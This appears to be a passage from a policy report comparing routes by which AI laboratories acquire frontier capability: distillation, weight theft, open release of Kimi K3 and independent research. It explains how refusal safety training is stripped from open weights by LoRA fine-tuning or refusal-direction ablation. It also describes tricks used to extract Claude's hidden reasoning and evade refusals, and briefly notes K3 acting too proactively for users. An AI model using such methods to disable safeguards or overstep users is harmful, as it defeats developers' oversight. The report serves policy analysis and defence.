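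- **A sparser mixture of experts.** K3 contains 896 small networks, or experts, in each of its expert layers and chooses 16 of them for each token. This lets the model store a great deal without using all of it every time.

Moonshot says these changes together made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor, Kimi K2, at turning computing power into capability. Outsiders can inspect the design because Moonshot published the weights and a 47-page technical report, but they can't check the training data, which it did not publish in full.

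Moonshot took some of K3's design from other laboratories' published work. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, K3 compresses its experts in essentially the same way as Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open model from the American company Nvidia. Nobody disputes that Moonshot was entitled to use this research.

The release dates make it unlikely that Fable was the main source of K3's ability. Fable was available briefly in June and returned on 1 July, 15 days before K3's launch. Braden Hancock of the Laude Institute argued that nobody could distil that much data, train a model and release it in two weeks, according to Punto Informatico's *Kimi K3 ha distillato Claude Fable?*. Even if Moonshot had started collecting data from Fable on 1 June, it would have had only 45 days before the launch. K3's training data also reportedly ends in early 2026, so Moonshot had probably collected most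 of its pre-training text before anyone outside Anthropic could use Fable.

Hancock's argument is much weaker against the claim that Fable helped at the end of K3's training. Once DeepSeek had the base model and the data, the last stages of training R1 took 41,000 chip hours, or about 80 hours on 512 chips. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its distillation traffic to a new Claude model within a day of that model's release. Moonshot could have collected some of Fable's answers in the same way and added them to a late round of fine-tuning. This would have taken more computing power because K3 is much larger than R1, but two weeks was not obviously too short.

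Anthropic's later report, published in September, tied Moonshot's traffic of more than 23 million exchanges from May to July mainly to Opus models rather than Fable. Some of those exchanges were requests from Moonshot's own customers, so they may not all have become training data. Opus is still a more plausible source than Fable for whatever K3 learned from Claude, partly because it had been available for much longer.

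K3 sometimes said that it was Claude. After a screenshot of this spread online, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, analysed the model's answers and found that it identified itself as Claude in a significant share of them. His analysis is better evidence than a single screenshot, but it does not show which Claude model any of K3's training text came from or how Moonshot got it.

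Several researchers thought that the White House had overstated its case. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that they pointed to the lack of evidence and, in some cases, to K3's technical innovations. Lambert said that if distillation made it easy to build a K3, everyone would be doing it. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs Arena, the company behind the blind coding test, told The Information that K3 challenged the idea that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American ones. The researcher Elie Bakouch also doubted that distillation explained the result, as did Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, even though OpenAI is one of the companies whose models Chinese developers are accused of distilling.

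K3 is weaker in cyber tasks and mathematics than in other areas, which The Decoder suggests could be a sign of distillation. One version of this idea, which thezvi found interesting, is that Fable refuses cyber requests, so a model trained on its answers would see few good examples of cyber work. But a model that is worse at difficult reasoning would have the same weaknesses. Greenblatt estimated that K3's pre-training was about eight months behind the frontier, and thezvi thought its later training was closer to the frontier, at least partly because of distillation.

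If Moonshot had a large supply of restricted chips, as alleged, it could have done more of the training itself, and distillation would be less necessary as an explanation. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, had said earlier in the year that the company could not simply add computing power and had concentrated on research and efficiency instead. Nobody has published enough evidence to settle which chips trained K3.

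The evidence suggests that Moonshot distilled Claude to some extent but built most of K3 through its own research, published ideas and a very large training run. K3's size alone explains much of its capability. It was the largest open model so far, and thezvi thought that, after allowing for benchmark scores that overstated its ability, it was not clearly better than expected for a Kimi model of that size.

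### What a downloader needs

The dispute does not affect what a downloader receives. The files total 1.56 terabytes and take roughly three and a half hours to download at one gigabit per second. Running the model is harder, as Moonshot recommends 64 or more AI chips with fast connections between them because larger groups of chips serve the model more efficiently. A smaller system can also work, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page for Dell customers lists one Dell server with Nvidia B300 chips as compatible.

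Most users don't need to own any of this hardware. On the day of the release, seven companies offered K3 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many model providers, and most charged the same price as Moonshot. The host can see users' requests, and users can't change the model freely, so someone who wants privacy or control has to run a copy on a machine they own or rent.

Software is no longer much of an obstacle either. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) announced two free tools, one for running K3 and one for training it further with reinforcement learning, both available the day the weights came out. The tools' developers worked with Moonshot and Nvidia because K3's unusual design broke many assumptions in existing software. Moonshot also published parts of its infrastructure, including code for moving data between experts on different chips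 and tools for running AI agents at scale. Unsloth, a company that adapts open models, later offered a version for llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on a personal machine.

An open release can therefore provide know-how that stolen weights do not. People who download K3 also get a technical report, working code and help from the developer, without which a thief would have to work out how to serve the model. Moonshot left out the training data and much of the training process, so even a skilled downloader could not rebuild K3 from what it published.

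The licence is free and lets people use, modify, fine-tune and sell K3, with two main conditions for large businesses. A company that hosts models for others must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot AI before using K3 commercially if the company and its affiliates have taken in more than $20 million in any 12-month period. Any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display the name "Kimi K3". Neither condition applies to purely internal use.

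Moonshot's July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 had only the second condition, so K3's terms are stricter. The newsletter Interconnected calls the $20 million threshold comically low, since nearly every cloud company that resells models exceeds it. K3's licence mainly protects Moonshot's hosting business. It has no rules on harmful uses beyond a general duty to obey the law, and it does not forbid training other models on K3's answers.

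### Fine-tuning, distillation and permanent copies

Fine-tuning lets a downloader adapt the model for much less than it cost to train. A common method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction. If *W* is one of the model's grids of weights, the new version is

*W′ = W + BA*

where *B* is tall and narrow and *A* is short and wide. Suppose *W* has 7,168 rows and 7,168 columns, or about 51 million weights. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, they contain 229,376 numbers between them, less than half a percent as many. Training only these needs far less memory, although the machine still has to hold and run the full model.

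Open weights also make distillation easier, just as stolen weights do. Fortune reports that Thinking Machines, a US laboratory, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early fine-tuning data for its Inkling model, which came out the day before K3. If Moonshot trained K2.5 on Claude's answers, some of what K2.5 learned from Claude may have passed into Inkling without Thinking Machines breaking Anthropic's terms.

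A developer cannot take back weights once other people have copied them. By the end of 27 July, at least one complete copy of K3 was on Hugging Face under an account other than Moonshot's. If Moonshot deleted its own page, this copy and the ones on private disks would remain. The licence has no expiry date and no clause for withdrawing permission. Semafor's technology editor argued that governments cannot stop software at the border and should reduce the risks by strengthening their own defences.

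Faults in released weights are also permanent. Moonshot warns that K3 can be too proactive and may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when a request is ambiguous or a small problem comes up. The provider of a closed model could correct such a fault for every customer at once. Moonshot can publish a better model, but it can't make people replace the copies they already have.

### How cheaply people remove safeguards

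Anyone with a model's weights can also train it to stop refusing harmful requests. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) did this to Meta's Llama 2 chat models in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, using a single graphics chip and spending less than $200 per model. The largest model then refused only about 1% of requests on two sets of harmful requests. Its general abilities stayed largely intact, because the method changed the model's willingness to answer rather than its knowledge.

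Later work made further training unnecessary. Arditi, Obeso, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. As a model reads a request, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged these over many harmful requests and over many harmless ones, then subtracted the second average from the first. This gives a direction *r*, which they scaled to length 1. They then changed each grid of weights *W* that writes to the activations:

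*W′ = W − r rᵀW*

Multiplying both sides by *rᵀ* gives *rᵀW′ = rᵀW − rᵀW = 0*, because *rᵀr* is 1. The output of the changed weights therefore has no component in the direction *r*, and the models mostly stopped refusing. The calculation requires some example requests and access to the weights, but no examples of harmful answers.

K3 is nearly 40 times as large as the biggest model in that study, and its layers pass information along differently, so the same recipe may not work unchanged. If it does work, the main cost would probably be briefly renting enough machines to hold K3. Only one person has to do this, because once they upload the modified version, everyone else can download it as easily as the original.

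K3 may have had few safeguards to remove. Early users told thezvi's sources that they met no safeguards against misuse in biology or cyber tasks, and he noted that Moonshot wrote almost nothing about risks in its launch post. These were informal reports from the first days, not a systematic test. AISI had got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals just by repeating its requests. Moonshot did not submit K3 to the White House's voluntary 30-day review before release.

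Developers can make safeguards harder to remove by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues (2025) filtered text about dangerous biology out of the pre-training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models then withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, far more than ordinary refusal training can withstand. They could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. The approach suits narrow bodies of knowledge better than cyber skills, which overlap heavily with ordinary programming.

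### Who builds on whose models

At first, open weights spread mainly from the United States to China. DeepSeek built two of its six R1 student models on Meta's Llama and the other four on Alibaba's Qwen. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing intelligence. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but Meta had no practical way to enforce them against people who already had the weights.

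By 2026, American companies were building on Chinese models too. Fortune reports that the programming software company Cursor used Kimi to help build its Composer 2 coding agent, and that the delivery company DoorDash gives lower-level work to Kimi K2.6. The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence* says that US businesses account for 30 to 46% of business use of Chinese open models through services such as OpenRouter. This figure is the American share of that traffic, not the share of American companies' AI work that Chinese models handle.

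Researchers elsewhere also use both countries' models. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese benchmark for AI agents that use tools and talk to customers, covers K3, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5 from China, gpt-oss and Google's Gemma 4 from the United States, and the Japanese llm-jp family. A laboratory that cannot afford to pre-train a large model can compare these and adapt whichever suits it best.

American developers continue to publish weights, but their open models are smaller than K3. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra has 550 billion parameters, about a fifth as many as K3, and uses 55 billion of them for each token. The largest Gemma 4 model in the Japanese benchmark has 31 billion. Size affects both how good a model is and who can use it, and smaller models are more useful to many small firms.

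*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes an open model with 36 billion parameters that uses 4 billion of them for each token. At four bits per parameter, its weights would take about 18 gigabytes, which fits on a high-end consumer graphics card. It beat OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.6 Luna, run at medium effort, on two benchmarks, but Luna was better at working with long documents and recalling facts accurately.

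### The benefits of openness

Some of the benefits of open weights are easy to confirm. A hospital or bank can run the model on its own machines, so its data never reaches the developer. A company can fine-tune the model on private material and keep using the same version for years, whatever happens to the developer. Researchers can examine the weights directly, and they can repeat one another's experiments without the risk that a provider will change or withdraw the model.

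Price competition is another benefit, but it did not appear immediately with K3 because most of the first hosts charged the same as Moonshot. Extra capacity mattered more at the start. Moonshot paused new subscriptions within days of the launch because it ran short of computing power, and other companies could serve K3 once they had the weights. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* describes a related motive for Moonshot, which could spread K3 far beyond its own machines by giving it away and compete with American developers that keep their weights private.

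On 24 July, two days after Kratsios's accusation, 25 companies published a letter urging Washington not to restrict open models prematurely. Genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* lists Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and IBM among the first signatories. Within a day the number had reportedly doubled to 50, including OpenAI and Google, but Amazon and Anthropic had not signed. According to Digital Trends, the signatories argued that downloadable models help people innovate and study security threats, and let organisations keep their AI systems on their own machines. Many of the signatories also profit from openness, including Nvidia, which sells chips to companies that host models.

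OpenAI's position shows that a company can support open models and still worry about their consequences. OpenAI signed the letter, but Ball argued in a post on X that a world dominated by open-weight models could end in "full AI communism", which he considered a dystopia. The two views are compatible if the most capable models pose the danger and weaker ones provide most of the benefits. But K3 was close enough to the frontier to make the two groups hard to separate, and a model that is safe to publish by itself may become more dangerous as people improve the tools used with it.

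Followers who rely on open weights also depend on the developer and its government to keep allowing releases. There have been reports that Beijing may limit foreign access to China's most advanced models. Such a limit could keep future weights from foreign users, but they would still have the ones they had already downloaded. Moonshot was still releasing weights on 5 November, when it published those of K3's successor, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports.

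## What happened when distillation was restricted

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made it harder for rivals to train on their models' answers, while theft, open release and independent research remained possible. The year is only a rough test of what happens when distillation becomes harder, because the companies tightened their defences gradually, distillers could turn to other American models, and in November the US government also limited Chinese companies' access to chips abroad.

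### What the providers changed

Anthropic has described its defences in more detail than OpenAI has. It searches account metadata for signs of a reseller's network. It then tries to identify the organisation behind the traffic so that it can act against all of that organisation's accounts at once.

Anthropic also runs classifiers, separate programs that check the requests themselves for attempts to extract training data. When Anthropic is confident that a set of requests belongs to a campaign, it blocks them and bans the accounts. It strengthened the classifiers around the launch of Fable 5 in June. If they were too strict, they would block ordinary businesses, so some distillation will probably get through.

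Summarising Claude's reasoning makes the answer less useful for training without blocking the request. Claude needs its full earlier reasoning to continue a long task, so the API also returns a "thinking signature", which Anthropic's system uses to find that reasoning when the next request arrives. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these signatures, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into text. Another laboratory asked Claude to "translate" its previous reasoning into various languages.

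Such tricks are hard to prevent. One laboratory, which Anthropic does not name, sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for extracting the reasoning. The vast majority failed, but the laboratory needed only the few that worked, which it then used in a larger campaign.

Preserved thinking, which Anthropic introduced with Fable 5.1, blocks a common technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Attackers would leave the encrypted reasoning in place but rewrite the conversation before it so that Claude revealed the reasoning. New API accounts can no longer change the system prompt, tools or messages that come before the reasoning. Older accounts are apparently exempt, so a distiller with a stolen key to one might avoid the restriction.

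Anthropic can also require users to verify their identity if it suspects they are reselling Claude or working from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. This should make banned accounts more expensive to replace, because a convincing identity document costs more than a disposable email address. The check is less effective against stolen keys, because their real owners may pass it.

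Companies can catch more by sharing information. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported in April that the three companies had begun doing so through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they founded with Microsoft. CNAS suggests they exchange hashes, short codes computed from prompts, which would let two companies discover they had received the same prompt without showing each other the text. An ordinary hash changes completely if the sender changes one word, so the system would need a kind of hash that also matches similar prompts.

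Legal concerns have slowed this cooperation. Competitors worry that sharing information could break antitrust law, and CNAS says the Stored Communications Act restricts what providers may disclose about their customers. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) argues that narrow sharing would probably be legal, but that cautious lawyers will limit it until the government issues clear guidance. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) notes that even perfect sharing would miss purchased conversation logs.

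### What the US government did, and how China answered

On 23 April, the White House issued NSTM-4, a memorandum on distillation signed by its science adviser, Michael Kratsios. The White House promised to tell American companies about foreign campaigns and who was running them, help the companies coordinate, and work with them on best practices. It promised only to "explore" punitive measures. *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), by the US think tank IAPS, called for specific accountability mechanisms and a policy linking distillation to chip access.

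The administration carried out much of the defensive part. In June, a presidential memo directed senior officials, including the head of the NSA, to work with companies to protect models from theft and copying (Government Executive, 2026). In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended defences.

A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, would go further. Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced it as H.R. 8283 on 15 April, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously a week later. Just Security explains how it would work:

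1. Within 180 days, the executive branch would identify the companies responsible for distillation campaigns and the networks that supplied them with fraudulent accounts.
2. It would publish a list of the attackers, report to Congress and update its assessment every year for three years.
3. A government committee would vote on whether to put each company on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist.
4. The president could also freeze a company's assets under a 1977 emergency powers law, but would not have to.

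Just Security considers this discretion useful because the president could offer to hold back sanctions if a company stopped. Adding a company to the Entity List would make it harder for the company to get American chips, but might not stop a US provider from answering its API requests. CNAS writes that the Commerce Department does not currently treat API answers as goods or technology covered by its export rules. An order under the emergency powers law could stop the provider from answering.

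The threats became more specific in July, after Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. On 23 July, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table". TechCentral reports that China's commerce ministry responded the following Monday by accusing the United States of "AI hegemonism" and threatening countermeasures if Washington harmed Chinese interests.

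Private talks were milder but settled little. The Straits Times reports that US officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. According to a US official, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. China is unlikely to ban distillation generally, because a national manufacturing policy from January encourages it for industrial uses. Chinese developers have since asked the industry regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection begins, so the dispute has left some of them unsure of the rules.

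By early December, the US measures had reached different stages:

| Measure | Date | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NSTM-4 | 23 April | Defensive work under way; no publicly known penalty on an accused laboratory for distillation |
| H.R. 8283 | Committee approval on 22 April | Apparently not passed |
| Sanctions and Entity List threats | 23 July | Still threats, as far as is publicly known |
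| AI Cyber Defense Act | 22 October | Referred to committee |
| Overseas computing rule | 19 November | In effect, with 90 days for existing operators to obtain licences |

Two later sources suggest that H.R. 8283 had stalled. Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass it on 15 November. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to add three bills on China's access to chips to the annual defence package. H.R. 8283 was not among them. If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The AI Cyber Defense Act, a weaker bill, would have a federal standards agency define distillation attacks and develop voluntary standards against them, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would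 Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

The Commerce Department blacklisted seven companies on 23 November, but none was one of the accused Chinese laboratories. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) identifies the seven as Megaspeed, a data-centre company suspected of helping China obtain chips, and six other Southeast Asian companies. Any effect the restrictions had on distillation by December therefore came from the providers' own defences and the fear of future penalties.

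### Distillers changed targets

Zhipu's response is the best described. Before it released GLM-5.3, its researchers built hacking exercises from public lists of software vulnerabilities and tried to get Fable to solve them. By Anthropic's account, Fable's safeguards against cyber misuse spoiled so many results that Zhipu gave up on Fable. It then used another American laboratory's best model to solve the exercises and Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. Anthropic says Zhipu's employees chose these models specifically because they thought the safeguards were weaker.

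The defence that worked here restricted a dangerous subject rather than distillation in general, so it would not have protected Fable's answers about ordinary programming. It also protected only one model. Zhipu needed just one strong model that would answer its questions, so the least protected leading model mattered more than the best protected one. Anthropic has an interest in showing that its safeguards work, but part of this account is unflattering to the company, because the weaker alternatives included a Claude model.

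GLM-5.3 was still good at cyber tasks, as the October test on Firefox showed. It might have been better if it had been trained on Fable's answers, but no one has published a comparison that measures the difference.

Moonshot may have changed targets too. Late in November, a Reuters story carried by The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), reported that Moonshot had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models because Anthropic's and OpenAI's had become harder to use. The claim comes from one anonymous person, who added that Google's and Meta's latest releases had made their models attractive sources. Moonshot might therefore have started using them even without the new defences. Google was already one of the three companies sharing information about distillers, but its models were evidently still attractive.

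ByteDance seems to have stopped distilling other companies' models by choice. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling any models but the company's own. One report said he wanted to avoid provoking the White House. If so, the threat of sanctions changed a large company's behaviour before the government had imposed any. Another report gave a reason unrelated to American restrictions, saying he believed copying Claude could help a company catch up but not overtake.

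Anthropic's traffic counts give little sign of an immediate effect. DeepSeek's large July campaign came after Anthropic had strengthened its classifiers. The published counts end that month, so they can't show whether preserved thinking or later improvements reduced the traffic.

### Late models and their causes

The Reuters story also contains the strongest public evidence that the defences slowed anyone down. Two people said Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but had not yet done so. One of them said increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. The person who described Moonshot's change of targets said the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot, but did not say by how much.

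The story separately forecasts delays from a new US rule on computing power. Until November, a Chinese company could avoid the ban on importing advanced chips by renting them in a data centre abroad. The rule requires a licence for such rentals above the equivalent of roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips. It also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for qualifying US companies.

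| Company | Attributed to distillation defences | Forecast from the chip rule |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | GLM-5.5 missed its planned date, partly because of the defences | Release could slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later |
| Moonshot | Development slowed by an unstated amount | Kimi K4 could slip to around mid-2027, and the gap between major models from 6 months to 12 or more |

Moonshot's 12-month forecast assumes that it loses all its overseas computing. The rule may not go that far, since operators can apply for licences. Moonshot is also looking for computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. The forecast is therefore close to a worst case and should not count as evidence of what the distillation defences achieved.

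The observed delays are small so far. GLM-5.5 was at most a few weeks late when Reuters published the story. It has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as GLM-5.4's base model, and Zhipu had not finished training it. A model that large can easily run late for reasons unrelated to Claude, such as a failed training run or a shortage of chips.

Moonshot's release schedule had not slowed by December 2026. The company released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026, K3 in July and K3.1 Pro in November. Its next major model would normally be due in January 2027. Development may well have slowed internally, but outsiders could not yet tell from the release dates.

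In late November, with GLM-5.5 delayed, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match the performance of models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters, but independent tests have not yet confirmed this. If they do, the delay will have set Zhipu back much less than the missed date suggests.

The anonymous sources are somewhat credible because part of what they say is awkward for the companies. A person who knows Moonshot's operations says the company needs American models' answers, which contradicts its public denial that K3's performance came from distillation. But people close to a delayed project may prefer to blame American defences rather than their own mistakes, and each claim about the effect of the defences rests on one person. The defences probably made distillation harder and caused some delay, but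 there is too little evidence to estimate the delay or to say whether the finished models will be worse.

### Separating the defences from the chip rule

The rule took effect on 19 November, and companies that already provided overseas computing have until about 17 February 2027 to obtain licences. The rule itself is therefore an unlikely cause of a delay that began before mid-November. It could still have had an earlier effect if data-centre owners expected it and backed out of deals. The Information reported in November that Moonshot had dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia, so chip access was already a problem for at least one laboratory around then.

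Delays after February will be harder to interpret, because a company may depend both on American models' answers and on rented chips. In simplified form:

*delay = other causes + a × reliance on American models + b × reliance on overseas chips*

Here *a* and *b* measure how much delay each kind of dependence causes. Moonshot relies heavily on overseas chips and, if the accusations are right, on American models too, so an observer can't tell from its releases alone which of the two matters more. That would require comparing Moonshot with a laboratory that distils but trains on chips in China, and with one that rents chips abroad but doesn't distil. ByteDance could serve for the second comparison if its ban is real and it rents enough computing abroad. Even then, the sample would be only a handful of companies, each releasing perhaps two major models a year.

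Better data would help more than a better method of comparison. The most useful records would be each laboratory's original schedule, its monthly chip use, and the dates when it ran short of training data. Providers would also have to publish how much suspected distillation they blocked and how much they found only afterwards. Without those figures, it would be unclear whether a fall in detected traffic meant that distillers had given up, moved to Google, or become better at hiding.

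Outsiders can see some signs of whether the defences are working. CNAS recommends mapping the reseller market, including its prices. If the defences are working, access to Claude through resellers should become more expensive or less reliable, regardless of chip supply. Test scores might also help, because a shortage of computing power should slow progress in most subjects, while losing Claude's answers should slow it most in areas such as coding and tool use, where distillers have concentrated. A laboratory could obscure this pattern by moving its remaining chips to the skills it cares about most.

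### What legitimate users lose

The defences affect many people who have never tried to copy a model. Researchers who study how Claude solves problems see only summarised reasoning. Preserved thinking prevents new developers from editing earlier parts of a conversation, even for innocent reasons such as shortening a long session. Identity checks require some users to give up more personal information, and a mistaken ban can interrupt a business that depends on the API.

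Thorbecke (2026), in *US panic is missing the point on Chinese AI*, writes that Anthropic, as a defence against distillation, put hidden code in its programming tool, Claude Code, to track users' locations. The company withdrew the code after critics said it invaded everyone's privacy. The episode also prompted a rare public warning from Beijing that Claude Code posed a serious threat.

Bans on reseller accounts also affect people in China who only want to use Claude. Thorbecke cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who thinks it is probably an exaggeration to treat all these accounts as part of systematic distillation. Many belong to students and professors who break Anthropic's rules by using Claude from China but are not building a rival to it.

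Researchers who train open models worry instead that legal penalties for distillation could deter their work. Providers' terms generally forbid customers from using a model's answers to build a competing one, but Nathan Lambert writes in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that providers have rarely enforced this. Universities and small companies have distilled closed models for years, often in ways that are hard to classify. A team might use GPT to create examples for a small program that converts PDFs to text, then train a new language model on the converted documents. Lambert asks whether that final model counts as distilled from GPT. If distillation carried legal penalties, a large company could pay lawyers to settle the question, but a university group might abandon the project.

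Lambert is more worried that Washington will make Chinese open-weight models too risky to use, even without banning them. American academics and small companies rely on these models, and he estimates that widely adopted replacements would take at least six months to build. Just Security supports tougher action against distillers but warns that full sanctions on a Chinese laboratory would raise hard questions for American companies whose products already run on the laboratory's models. It recommends exemptions and time to adjust.

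## How the four routes rank on the five measures

Distillation requires a training system, theft requires an intruder or an insider, open release requires a willing owner, and independent research requires nearly everything a frontier developer has. The table compares the four routes, mostly using figures from the cases. "Measured" entries come from counts or tests, some done by the companies involved. "Estimated" entries are calculations that depend on assumptions, and "judged" entries are inferences from the cases.

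| Route | Cost to the follower | Speed | Fidelity | Detectability | What it carries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation through an API | At most $4–10 million for the answers in the February campaigns, plus training (estimated) | Collection can start within a day of a model's launch (measured); a finished student takes weeks or months (judged) | Partial: R1's 32B student kept 97% of its teacher's score in mathematics and 87% in science (measured) | High, but the provider may recognise the traffic late (judged) | Chosen skills and some habits; few safeguards (judged) |
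| Weight theft | Unknown for the intrusion (judged); under $5 per million tokens to run a model in 2024 (estimated) | Hours to months to copy the file, with no training afterwards (estimated) | Exact (judged) | Low if the thief keeps the copy secret (judged) | Every ability, hidden traits and removable refusals; little know-how (judged) |
| Open release | Nothing for the file; $1.19 to $46 for one long cyber test (estimated) | Four months behind the frontier on average, then hours to download (estimated) | Exact copy of a model about 8 ECI points below the best (measured) | The release is public, but private use is almost invisible (judged) | The same as theft, often with a technical report and working code (judged) |
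| Independent research | $5.9 million for R1's main training runs (estimated); far more for the whole programme (judged) | About four months from o1's announcement to R1 (measured) | R1 equalled o1 on the AIME but scored only 64% as much on obscure facts (measured) | Very low before launch (judged) | Know-how and tools for the next model (judged) |

The fidelity figures come from different tests and different pairs of models, so the ranking of the routes is more reliable than the size of the gaps between them.

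### The orderings and their trade-offs

Theft ranks first for fidelity, because the thief gets an exact copy and can target the developer's best model. A downloader also gets an exact copy, but only of what the owner chose to publish. How much the downloader misses depends on the task. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological risk. On the broader Epoch index, however, GPT-5 was well ahead of it. Distillation and independent research usually give a less complete result than theft or open release. Distillation's advantage over research depends on the size of the student model. It was large for DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter models but disappeared at full size.

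Open release costs the recipient least because the owner has already paid for the training. Independent research costs the most. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts who put DeepSeek's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. Only part of that sum can be attributed to R1, since the hardware served all of DeepSeek's work, but a follower needs access to similar hardware before it can start. Distillation falls between the two. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, argue that the Chinese companies went ahead with distillation because the expected expense and punishment were trivial compared with what they gained.

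Theft can't be reliably ranked by cost. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device, and gives $500,000 as an example price for a method of breaking into the Chrome browser. Either would be only one step in an intrusion, and an employee with the right access might need neither.

Running costs reduce the value of both stolen and open weights. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes a scenario in which training stays at about GPT-4's level while running a model comes to require 100 times as much computing power. Stealing the weights would then save only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which falls about fourfold each year. RAND gives a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, so two years later the saving would be about $5 million. Training has not levelled off in this way, so the weights of a current model save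 their holder far more. But the thief or downloader still has to pay for every answer, so a follower with few chips will get less from the weights than the model's test scores suggest.

Speed depends partly on when a follower can start. A thief can copy a model before its developer releases it, while a distiller has to wait until the provider sells access. Epoch AI points out that companies could keep their strongest models for themselves or for selected customers, which would make distillers wait longer.

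Anyone who relies on open release has to wait for a model's owner to publish the weights. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares five releases. OpenAI published the weights of the largest GPT-2 model 264 days after announcing GPT-2, and Moonshot took 11 days with Kimi K3. The weights of Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss came out on the day of the announcement. Owners also change their minds about open release. Epoch notes that Meta's chief executive argued for open models in 2024, but that by April 2026 Meta was reportedly planning to keep its next model closed, at least at first. Baidu, a Chinese technology company, abandoned its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek-R1 came out.

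Research can be slow even when a follower has nothing left to discover. Epoch imagines a follower that learns all of a rival's methods on the day the rival releases a model. The follower would still need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the rival would keep improving in the meantime.

Distillation is the easiest route to notice because every request has to reach a machine that the provider or one of its partners controls. Intermediaries can hide who is sending the requests, however. CNAS describes routing services such as OpenRouter, which can present their own credentials to a provider instead of the customer's. The service has records that would identify the customer but isn't obliged to share them. A distiller that runs its own routing software leaves no such records with anyone else, but it still can't hide the prompts, because the model needs them to answer. A theft may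 leave traces only in the developer's own network logs, and independent research gives outsiders very little to look for.

Independent research does most to help a follower build its next model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast stolen weights, which a thief can use at once, with stolen know-how, which can improve many later models. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to make a model more helpful. A rival that learned this method before its publication could have improved every language model it trained afterwards, provided it had the computing power, data and engineers. A follower without these might only be able to sell the idea to someone better equipped.

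The routes that deliver a finished model fastest therefore do the least to help a follower build another. A distiller can at least query each new model the provider launches and ask only about the skills its own model lacks, which partly makes up for distillation's lower fidelity.

### Published comparisons

CNAS treats espionage and distillation as separate ways for China to make up for its shortage of chips, alongside a third effort to obtain more computing power directly. It separates the two because American companies have spent heavily on protecting their weights, and distillation bypasses those defences because it doesn't require access to the weights. The table likewise lists an intrusion only for theft. CNAS has no separate category for open release, which it discusses mainly as a way for distilled capability to spread within China. The table gives open release its own row because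 people can download and use a released model without distilling anything.

RAND's 2024 study listed distillation alongside break-ins and bribery, but most of the experts RAND consulted agreed that the feasibility of AI-specific attacks was very uncertain. The 2026 campaigns removed much of the doubt about whether a company could collect answers on a large scale, but not about how much capability those answers would transfer.

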